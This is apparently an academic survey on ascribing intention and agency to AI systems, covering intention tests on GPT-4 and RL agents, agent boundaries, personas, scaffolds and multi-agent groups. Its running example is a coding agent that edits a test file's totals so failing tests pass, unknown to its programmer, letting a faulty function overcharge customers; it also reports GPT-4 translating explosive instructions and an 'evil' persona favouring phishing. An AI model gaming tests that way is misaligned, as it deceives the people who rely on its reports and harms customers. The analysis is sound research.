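Ward and colleagues reinterpret published results on reinforcement-learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on these levels kept running to the end even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Because its policy did not change when the coin was almost guaranteed, Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, and they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They admit they could not check every set of outcomes. Strictly, the result for the standard agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

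In their demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the researchers use single prompts. They give the model a scenario, add a sentence that makes an outcome certain, and check whether the meaning of its reply changes. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical attention. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, and continued if the user had mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

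Another of their cases shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, like a driver who runs over a pedestrian without realising that it is his uncle. Or it may have known, and the added words shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. In that case, they say, GPT-4 may have given the user the instructions intentionally.

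Besides guaranteeing an outcome, the added sentence gives the model information and may contain a word that triggers a trained refusal. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that an action in the world counts as an intervention in a causal model only under some interpretation that connects the two. Nothing guarantees that adding "I already know how to make C-4" intervenes only on the user's knowledge. The ambulance sentence has the same problem, because a model that had only learned which advice suits which emergency would also have changed its answer.

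Replies also change when nothing relevant has changed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting a neutral sentence into an agent's reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of cases. That experiment had a different set-up, but it suggests that testers should compare the effect of the sentence that guarantees an outcome with the effect of an irrelevant sentence, over many runs.

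Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the demonstrations into benchmarks. One has 669 multiple-choice questions about being helpful or harmless, each with two helpful options, one neutral and two unhelpful. In one example, a user is struggling to save money, and one option is to suggest a budget. The model chooses an option, then gets the question again with an added sentence saying that the user has already made a budget. It scores if its first choice was helpful and it then switches to the other helpful option or the neutral one. Random choice would score 16%. GPT-4, two of the Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly, while the smallest models did worst.

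These scores are much too high to be noise, but it is less clear that they measure intention. A model that understands the added sentence can infer that suggesting a budget is now pointless. Ward, Yang and colleagues attribute the small models' low scores to weaker reasoning and adaptation. They also acknowledge that using GPT-4 to write the questions introduces some circularity.

Their other benchmark has 915 scenarios in which a slightly unethical step would serve a goal given in the prompt. In one, the goal is to get the user a better job, and the only suitable post is held by the user's boss. The model can advise the user to talk about their ambitions or to spread rumours about the boss. To score, it must pick the rumours when told that no other post is available, and only then. No model did this consistently, and several scored near the 25% expected from random choice. GPT-3.5 scored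 higher than the more capable GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4's lower tolerance for unethical actions. A low score can therefore reflect either reluctance to act unethically or a failure to see that the step would help.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to the design of training algorithms rather than to the running system. In this version, an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause it. That seems a reasonable question to ask about a design, but the reasons it uncovers are presumably the designers' rather than the system's.

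### Models, alternatives and utilities

The subjective version requires the agent to have a causal model, and some systems may not have one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) concerns agents that learn which actions are rewarded without learning a model of how the world responds. It considers the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might produce it and act because of that belief. This account does not require planning, and training makes an action more likely if it tends to bring about a rewarded result. The paper concedes that calling this a belief may stretch the word. Ward and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Richens and Everitt that an agent needs an approximate causal model of its environment to behave near-optimally across many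 changes to it. The result applies only to systems that are that robust, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how robust language models are.

The choice of variables in a model can change the verdict, and even with an agreed model, the verdict depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, worth 3. Working costs him 1, so the job yields 7. Compared with not working, which yields 0, he intended both the money and the impression, because not working would be at least as good as the job only if he were guaranteed both. If he had instead been expected to take another job, with the same pay, that would please his parents, worth 2, the alternative would yield 6. Guaranteeing that he also impressed his girlfriend would raise it to 9, so compared with that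 job, he intended only to impress her. Similarly, the coding agent's reasons for editing the tests rather than stopping may differ from its reasons for editing them rather than repairing the function. Anyone who reports an intention based on this test should say which alternative they used.

The tester can use the behavioural version without specifying the system's utilities, but its link to the subjective version still assumes that the system maximises a utility function. We stipulated one for the delivery robot. A language model that answers differently after a small change of wording may have no stable ranking of outcomes for the formula to use.

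### Reasons for a choice and commitment over time

The definition covers a single decision. Ward and colleagues say it also captures commitment, because the agent chooses a policy, which settles its future decisions too. Bratman meant something stronger by commitment. He held that an intention resists reconsideration, which requires that the agent be able to reconsider.

On an ordinary day, the test can't distinguish a delivery robot that recalculates the best option at every junction from one that commits to the delivery at the dock and reconsiders only if something important changes. Both make the trip, and both stay at the dock if the parcel is going to arrive anyway. To tell them apart, we would have to offer each a slightly better errand halfway through the trip. The robot that recalculates would take it, while the committed robot would carry on, like the theatregoer who pays a little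 more than she expected. Carrying on gives up some utility, so unless we count the resources used in reconsidering, the committed robot is no longer optimal in the sense that the equivalence proof requires. It therefore fits the proof's assumptions less well than the other robot does, even though it is closer to the working definition of intention.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises an older definition, from Cohen and Levesque (1990), of intention as "choice with commitment". This definition gives intentions the roles that Bratman described, one of which is that an agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic deals with plans over time but cannot represent utilities or express counterfactuals, both of which the delivery test relies on.

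*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) measures something closer to persistence. It builds a graph of an agent's observed behaviour and, for a specified desire, adds up the probabilities of all the paths from the agent's present state that fulfil it. If the total stays high over many steps, this suggests that the agent is persisting. But if someone listed making noise among the delivery robot's desires, the robot would score highly on that too, because it makes noise on every trip. To get evidence of both a reason and a commitment, a tester would have to guarantee the outcome before the robot sets off in some runs, and offer it a better errand halfway through others.

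## How does the choice of boundary change what can be ascribed?

The delivery robot's casing made it obvious where the robot ended. Most software has no such visible edge, so anyone who wants to test it for reasons or commitment must first choose a system boundary, which separates the agent from its environment. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't help with this choice. It represents an agent as a rule that takes the history so far to an action, and an environment as a rule that takes the history so far to an observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that the two are therefore symmetric, since swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

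### Four conditions and the choices behind them

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for genuine agency. A system must define its own individuality, be a source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) splits the third condition into having goals and adapting to them, which makes four. It argues that judging whether a system meets any one of the four requires a prior choice, and it calls the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

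| Condition | What it requires of the system | What an observer must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | Its actions originate in it | Which variables to include in a causal model |
| Goals or norms | Some goal regulates its exchanges with the environment | What makes a goal meaningful rather than trivial |
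| Adaptivity | It adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal | Which changes in behaviour count as adaptation |

Their example for individuality comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. If a person holding a stick uses it to act and perceive, we could count the stick as part of the person, but it may also just be an object in their hand. For the source of action, they describe a wrecking ball knocking down a wall. One could say that the wall performs the action of falling, but the energy came from the ball and its operator.

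Work on inverse reinforcement learning established that every record of behaviour fits some goal, so ascribing goals requires a choice. Adaptivity has a similar problem. A fixed rule that turns the heating on below 19 degrees adapts if any change in output counts, since its output varies with the temperature, but not if its response to the *same* temperature has to change.

### What depends on the boundary and what does not

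Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. He considers a program that learns to play video games. It shrinks each picture of the screen before a neural network rates the possible moves, and we can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program behaves the same way whichever we choose.

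Jiang's most extreme case concerns the random-number generator that supplies a simulated game's chance events. The generator is itself a deterministic program, so anyone who knew its internal setting could work out those events in advance. If we draw the boundary at the screen, the agent has only the picture to go on. If we draw it at the computer's memory, the state that the agent receives includes the generator's setting, and nothing that happens during the game is random any more. (Abel and colleagues describe this as drawing the boundary so that it includes the generator.)

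In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a game ends with a choice between two doors, and the generator determines which one hides a prize. The player can raise the chance that the prize is behind door A from 50% to 90% by making certain moves earlier in the game. If the boundary is at the screen, the best policy is to make those moves and then open door A. If the boundary is at the memory, the best policy is to work out where the prize is and open that door, which always wins. The earlier moves then make no difference, so the best policy can include any of them.

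A player that makes the early moves and opens door A wins 90% of its games wherever we draw the boundary, because the boundary doesn't affect a fixed policy's expected return. But its play is optimal by the first standard and suboptimal by the second, under which its early moves were also unnecessary. This matters for ascription because several methods, including the agent hypothesis that Orseau and colleagues use, infer a goal by comparing what a system does with what would best achieve that goal. Jiang also shows that demonstrations from a player with access to the generator can be useless for training a player without it, since they may omit the early moves.

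### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for whether a system is the source of its actions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

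Their main example is a mouse on a patch of ice, with a square on either side of it. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. The mouse will head left if someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and the mouse learns of this. It will also head left if, instead, the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

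The test can then separate what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

The thermostat that counted as intending a warm room under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. For most reinforcement-learning systems, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy no longer changes.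 Language models complicate this, since a model with fixed weights may still act differently when its context includes a statement that the consequences have changed.

So a boundary also has to settle how far back in time the system extends. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes the opposite approach to Kenton and colleagues, with a definition that considers only the finished machine and leaves out how it came about. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.)

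The causal test also gives different results for different sets of variables. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people who model the making of a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The test then identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. The second leaves out the blueprint, and the thermometer becomes the decision. The third keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, and the thermometer becomes the goal. These results are consistent because all three models describe the same designer's work at different levels of detail.

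### A plan in a file

The same issues arise when a language model keeps notes. Suppose a company uses a model to move its customer records to a new database. On Monday, the model writes a plan to a file: copy the records, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals only if they match. On Tuesday, a new session starts with none of Monday's context. It reads the file, compares the records, finds a mismatch and leaves the originals alone.

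If the boundary excludes the file, the agent is a single session. Tuesday's session responds to the text in the file as it would if a user had typed it. It may form an intention on Tuesday, but it can't have kept one overnight. If the boundary includes the file, the agent is the series of sessions plus the file. This larger system has a state that dates from Monday, guides what it does on Tuesday and rules out deleting unmatched records. That makes the plan a candidate for an intention of the kind Bratman described.

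It is only a candidate, however. If Tuesday's session ignored the file, or abandoned the plan for any slightly quicker method, the larger system would contain a stored plan but no intention in the working sense. A tester could check by offering the session a small shortcut, like the better errand in the delivery robot example. The boundary would also affect how we describe tampering. If someone edits the file overnight so that it says to delete the originals immediately, they have given the session bad instructions on the narrow boundary, but have altered the agent's own plan on the wide one.

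The causal test follows the same pattern as the thermometer. If Tuesday's session only carries out what the file says, then writing the plan is the decision, like drawing the blueprint, as long as our causal model includes the file. When we leave the file out, Tuesday's work appears to be the decision.

Even a classification based on a system's internal workings depends on whether the boundary includes the file. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish systems that have no memory, systems that have memory but respond by fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They argue that only systems of the third kind can be agents. Nothing carries over from one session to the next if the file is left out. Including it gives the system a memory, and if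 the model also writes itself instructions for handling future requests, one could argue that the system's rules change too, although the model's weights don't.

### Does this make agency arbitrary?

McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. Abel and colleagues say the choices that make up a frame are arbitrary, which seems to favour the second answer. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of the system.

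But a claim can be relative to a frame and still be objective within it. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Likewise, it is a fact that Tuesday's session began without Monday's context, and also a fact that the sessions and the file together kept a plan overnight. Kagan and colleagues also need a frame, because whether a system has an internal memory depends on what counts as internal.

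An ascription can also be wrong within a frame. In a common reinforcement learning design, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues show that a plausible diagram of this design is mistaken. It treats the critic as the only agent and implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Their test finds two agents, the actor and the critic. When the system is modelled with fewer variables, the test finds one agent, which has an incentive to control the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both results as accurate.

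The comparison with motion is limited. Physicists can convert a description exactly from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically or formally proved their main claim. Jiang supplies a small part of what is missing by showing that some quantities change with the boundary and that a fixed policy's expected return does not.

The word "arbitrary" also covers two kinds of choice. Moving the boundary changes which thing we are talking about. A lorry weighs more with its load than without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on perspective. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality might seem different from the other conditions for this reason, and say that their argument doesn't depend on individuality alone. Choosing what counts as a meaningful goal changes the standard we apply to the same thing, like deciding how high a hill must be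 to count as a mountain. The worry about arbitrariness is more serious here, but their argument shows only that we need a standard, not that every standard is equally good.

### Choosing a boundary

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that one could turn Dennett's intentional stance into a rule for preferring the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. In the database case, someone who treats Tuesday's session as the whole agent can predict what it will do if they read the file first. Someone who includes the file in the agent can also explain why steps taken in different sessions fit together. Including the office printer would explain nothing more, so the rule excludes it. But the rule won't always give a single answer. For example, an engineer who wants to know why one session misread the file will find the narrow boundary more useful.

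Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to relying on the intentional stance because it is possible to predict behaviour without finding the mechanism that causes it. The rule can partly meet this objection if it requires evidence from interventions. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose only variables they know how to measure and change. The plan file easily qualifies, since a tester can delete it, edit it or swap it for another system's and observe how the system behaves in later sessions.

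The causal test can't always determine how many agents there are. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the test assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error, caused by the case violating one of the test's assumptions. Two sessions working towards the same goal would presumably cause the same problem.

Whichever boundary an investigator picks, the evidence and the conclusion have to be about the same system. For example, a plan that survives in a file does not show that the weights contain a lasting intention. Similarly, evidence that a training process adapted to its environment does not show that the resulting policy would still adapt.

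### Systems that draw their own boundary

On the original account by Barandiaran and colleagues, the observer has less to choose. They required a system to define its *own* individuality, but Abel and colleagues ask only that it have a boundary. A living cell shows what the stronger requirement means, since its chemistry builds and repairs the membrane that holds the chemistry together. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise bases agency on organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another. It therefore gives only a secondary role to Markov blankets, a popular statistical way of drawing boundaries. (A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once we know them, leave the inside of a system with nothing more to tell us about the outside.)

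Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the original conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. They argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own goals, is only partly the source of its interaction with the environment, and is not even directly affected by its own activity. The last point is less clearly true of the database system if its file counts as part of it, because what the system writes on Monday affects what it does on Tuesday. But the system still doesn't build or maintain the machinery it runs on, and in a typical set-up programmers would have arranged for later sessions to read the file.

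One argument for requiring a system to draw its own boundary, as Ohmura and colleagues explain it, is that the alternative leads to a regress. If an outside agent has to draw the boundary, something else must have drawn the boundary around that agent, and so on. The regress doesn't seem to follow, because an observer can pick out a system without being what makes it one. An anatomist who decides where the heart ends and the arteries begin doesn't bring the heart into existence. Ohmura and colleagues themselves separate the question of who draws the boundary from the question of how an action starts. On their view, an action has to start from a cause inside the system, and this requirement takes the boundary for granted.

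Self-production doesn't remove every choice either. A spider builds and repairs its web and would starve without it, so we still have to decide whether the web is part of the spider. The account also allows agents much larger than a single organism. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* argues that this approach, unlike one based on intention, can show that groups and combined human-machine systems are autonomous agents.

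Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have autonomous agency, which requires a system's goals to be its own. The working definition of intention does not require this, so an AI system could have an intention in that sense even if its designers supplied both its goal and its boundary.

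## Which part of a deployed AI system could have the intention?

If an AI system can have an intention whose goal its designers supplied, we still have to say which part of the system has it. The weights, one running instance, the assistant character, the scaffold and the programmer all contributed when the coding agent changed the totals in the test file.

List answers a similar question about free will, which he thinks only an intentional agent can have. He ascribes free will to the whole AI system, meaning the choice-making agent that the computer implements, just as we ascribe it to a person and not to the person's brain. He finds it counterintuitive that a smartphone could acquire free will by running an app. By the same reasoning, intention would belong to the implemented system and not to the chips. But this leaves several candidates, because a computer can implement a model, a single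 conversation, or a model with its tools.

### The weights

The weights didn't change when the programmer typed her request or while the agent worked, so they can't have contained an intention to get these three tests to pass. At most, they could contain a general policy, like a driver's policy of always wearing a seat belt. For example, the policy might be to get failing tests to pass by the quickest route. It would last until the developer retrained the model, and any exact copy of the weights would contain it too.

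Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" that are neither abstract models nor pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his three reasons for denying that we talk to the model: it is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts to fit any single set of beliefs and desires.

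We can avoid the first problem by considering only models that are running, but the third is harder to avoid. If the same weights edit the test file for one programmer and repair the function for another who words the request differently, they seem to contain something more like a disposition to form various intentions. Such a disposition is not an intention, just as being quick to anger is not intending to shout at someone.

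### One conversation

The instance is a better candidate because its context includes the request, the test file and the results. But an instance, or running copy of the model, need not be on one machine. A service may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine usually handles many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the hardware from the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines process it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison of the virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which also exists on machines around the world but is real enough for customers to put things in it.

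The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that the partner who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion. His reason, quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), is that the only continuity between one step and the next is a textual record. If he is right, an intention could last no longer than a single step.

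Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text carries over. For each token, the model's attention layers compute and cache a *key*, which indexes the information at that position, and a *value*, which contains the information. At a later token, they compute a *query*, compare it with the cached keys, and draw most on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. In one example, the information that a Claude model carried over included a representation of the word "rabbit", the rhyme it was going to use at the end of a line it had not yet begun.

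Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights together determine everything in the cache. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache by running the model over the transcript again. But Birch would then be accepting that the cached state exists, and a state can guide the next word even if it can be recomputed. The transcript alone did not contain "rabbit", and a different model reading the same words might have planned another rhyme.

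Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, and Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about these cases. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the last, so the quasi-agent survives the switch. Beckmann and Butlin count two successive minds, because the second model can't use the first one's cache. If a new model took over the verse after the words "His hunger", it might well aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit".

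Whether an intention survives a change of model may depend on whether the plan is in the text. If the coding agent has written that it will change the test file next, another model can take up that plan. An unwritten plan survives only if the new model happens to form the same one. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) expects that a conversation would stay coherent even if two models took turns producing single tokens, though he has not tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. That seems too strict for states such as the planned rhyme, which affect many tokens, but his example shows that a coherent transcript is poor evidence of a single lasting intention.

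It is also unclear how much we claim about an instance when we say that it wants something. Chalmers defines a quasi-desire as whatever we can interpret a system as desiring from its behaviour, and admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), use the stronger view, close to Dennett's, that a system really has beliefs and desires if ascribing them successfully predicts its behaviour. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman describe instances as tending to be helpful, honest and harmless, and as also having whatever goals the prompt supplies. The coding agent's instance would then want to help the programmer and, because she asked, want the tests to pass.

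Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply similar reasoning to a model that used the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. One way to explain this is that the model intended the two names to be equivalent, and they count the success of such explanations as evidence that language models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue by contrast that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind, and that the models' outputs are therefore meaningless. Like Dennett and List, the two pairs disagree partly about whether predictive success is enough for a system to have intentions.

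### The character

If a user tells an instance to speak as a villain, its apparent goals change at once. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers two metaphors for this. In the simpler one, the system plays a single character. In the more nuanced one, it is a superposition of "simulacra", the many possible characters still consistent with the conversation so far.

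Suppose we restart the coding agent several times from the moment just after its first repair failed. In some runs it edits the tests, and in others it goes back to the function. The context at that moment fitted both a careful programmer and one who cuts corners, and the model had not settled on either. On the simpler metaphor, the assistant intended to edit the tests roughly as a character in a play intends to poison a rival. On the other metaphor, there may have been no such intention until shortly before the edit.

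Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that comparisons with role-play typically presuppose an underlying agent. An actor who plays a poisoner has intentions of her own, such as remembering her lines. If the model has no intentions of its own, then nobody is playing the role, and the comparison doesn't explain what produces the behaviour. The coding agent's edit also did real harm, unlike a stage poisoning, because it let a faulty function overcharge customers.

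Keeling and Street defend the view that characters really have mental states, including intentions. They place a character in the interaction between the user and the model, each of which predicts the other's behavior by modeling its mind. Because the character is not inside any one model, it can persist when several models contribute to it. They compare the character to a "glider" in Conway's Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid whose squares only switch on and off. Following Dennett, they count such a pattern as real if it allows more efficient predictions than a full description of what underlies it.

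Keeling and Street apply this standard to two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Ascribing desires to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game, but an explanation in terms of the two players alone is simpler and more robust, so the characters don't count as having minds. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character does meet the standard. They are right only if there is no equally good explanation in terms of the user and the model, which sceptics will dispute. Their account also fits conversation better than a coding agent that works through the night while its user sleeps, because the character is supposed to arise with a user, who is absent for most of that time.

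Beckmann and Butlin look for characters inside the model instead. They call a character a *persona* if it has a stable profile of values and traits that we can identify again in other conversations. Much of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. In one model, four directions in the space of activity accounted for 70% of the variation between roles; the same share took 8 and 19 directions in the other two. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ones such as ghost and demon. One model's activity drifted away from the teacher end during a conversation that gradually led it to claim it was conscious. When the researchers limited this drift, the claims disappeared.

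In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a similar conversation and edited the cache for the model's earlier turns, moving the stored activity about 15% towards the assistant. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". So the character seems to last from turn to turn partly because the model attends to traces of its earlier turns.

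A result from Gilg and colleagues (2026) bears more directly on what a character wants. They found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. When the model acted as the usual assistant, activation along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. With an "evil" persona active, it was strong for phishing. We would not expect this reversal if the model had its own preferences and the persona changed only how it expressed them.

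A model can play a character without adopting the character's goals. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a model that plays Voldemort while still acting as the helpful assistant refuses harmful requests, but a model with a deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. "Playing a role" is a good description of the first model, and the assistant's goals still govern its behaviour. With the deeply induced persona, the goals that govern the behaviour have changed, so the character is a better candidate for having the intention.

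Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways of counting personas as minds. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one conversation during which one persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, it is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona wherever the model runs, so a single "helpful assistant" could be active on thousands of servers at once. The model-persona view has the same problem with specific intentions as the weights did, because an assistant in another conversation has no state that guides it towards passing these three tests. But the view could suit standing goals, such as being helpful.

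The first view can locate the specific intention, but it implies that some minds begin with access to a predecessor's plans, because the cache survives a change of persona. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and we usually regard him as the same person before and after the accident. If an assistant's character shifted after it had started to repair the function, and it went on with the repair, the intention would seem to belong to the conversation rather than to either character.

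Both persona views are easier to defend if personas have natural boundaries. Some evidence suggests that models tend to settle into certain profiles and resist leaving them, but it is incomplete, and the study of the 275 roles used fairly small models.

### The model with its scaffold and memory

A language model without tools can't find out whether an edit worked. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) makes a similar point about belief, noting that a simple chatbot can't check whether a particular pot is full of water. He thinks we can use the word "belief" with less caution as designers add capabilities, up to systems that have cameras and control robots. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) list as an open problem what counts as action for a system that can do so little. The scaffold partly solves this problem for the coding agent.

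The scaffold may also supply the commitment. Suppose it contains a loop that reruns the model until all the tests pass. The model finds a new approach each time, but without the loop it would stop after two failures. The loop can't generate approaches itself. Neither alone meets the working definition of an intention, but together they have a state that settles the goal, guides varied steps towards it and resists revision. This is the best reason to ascribe the intention to the whole system, as List's answer would suggest.

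However, the loop is too resistant to revision. Bratman's theatregoer would reconsider if the tickets cost ten times what she expected, but the loop would keep running even if passing the tests had become pointless. For the combined system to do more than persist, some part of it must be able to stop the loop for a good reason.

An intention in such a system can last as long as the scaffold stores it and keeps using it. It is less clear what would make a later system the same agent. If an engineer replaces the model and keeps the notes, the plans survive, but the new model may carry them out differently. If she keeps the model and deletes the notes, the plans are lost, but the system's way of carrying out plans remains. For a particular intention, such as the database plan, it is more useful to ask whether the later system still takes steps because of the earlier plan.

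### A group of agents

In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) ask when a group is an agent in its own right. They give three conditions for any agent: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that specify how things should be, and it can process both so as to act when the two don't match. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright can meet these conditions, and a group can too if its members' contributions combine in the right way.

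Suppose three language-model agents have to move a shop's customers to a new payment system and switch off the old one. The planner has the list of stages but not the details of how to carry them out. The coder receives only the current stage. The reviewer has rules for approving changes but no information about what the changes are for. They pass work to each other through a shared task board, and no agent has the whole plan.

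The board and the agents' contexts could together meet the first two conditions, since they record which customers have moved and which still need to. To test the third, suppose an engineer accidentally moves 200 customers back to the old system overnight. If the board shows the mismatch, the planner reopens the stage, and the coder moves the customers again, then the group has corrected its course towards a goal. If each agent carries on with its next task, the three are more like an assembly line.

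List and Pettit also show why we can't always work out a group's view by counting its members' views. Suppose the three agents agree to switch off the old system if, and only if, all the customers have moved and the new system works. They then vote:

| | Have all the customers moved? | Does the new system work? | Switch off the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder | Yes | No | No |
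| Reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. One solution is to vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from the results. The group then decides to switch off the old system, although two of its three members, asked separately, would reject this. The decision guides what the group does next, but it would be a mistake to ascribe it to most of the members.

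A group intention could outlast every original member, as a committee's policy can, if new agents take over the roles and keep working from the same board. The main worry is that an engineer who divided up the work and wrote the rules for the board may have planned every stage, and the three agents may only be carrying out her plan. The group is a better candidate for having the intention if it copes with problems she didn't foresee. Running all three agents on the same weights wouldn't by itself make the group a single agent, since their contexts differ. But they would be more likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

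### People and AI systems together

Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that with machines such as self-driving cars and military robots, we should often look for agency in the collaboration between people and machines. He accepts that a car can pursue a goal, respond to its surroundings and follow rules within a limited domain. But it does so under the authority of people who set the goal, monitor the car's performance and can stop or change it. He therefore thinks the car acts together with the people in charge of it, and that it is misleading to treat it as acting independently.

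In the coding case, the programmer set the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it. We could say that they were trying together to clear the test failures. This shared intention would last as long as she kept the goal and an agent kept working towards it, so replacing the agent on Tuesday would not necessarily end it.

The account works less well for the edit to the test file, because the programmer didn't know about it and would have rejected it. If we ascribe the intention behind the edit to the pair, we make her a party to a plan that defeated her own purpose. Ascribing only the shared goal to the pair doesn't explain why the agent chose that way of pursuing it. Nyholm's view can accommodate this if the pair has the overall aim and the agent has its own narrower intentions within it, as an employee can choose a bad way of doing what a manager asked.

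The candidates suit different kinds of intention:

| Candidate | Persistence | Unity | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until retraining; exact copies share any policy | Low across contexts | None until a computer runs them |
| Instance | One conversation; a change of model may end an unwritten plan | Fairly high, unless the character shifts | Produces text; needs tools to do more |
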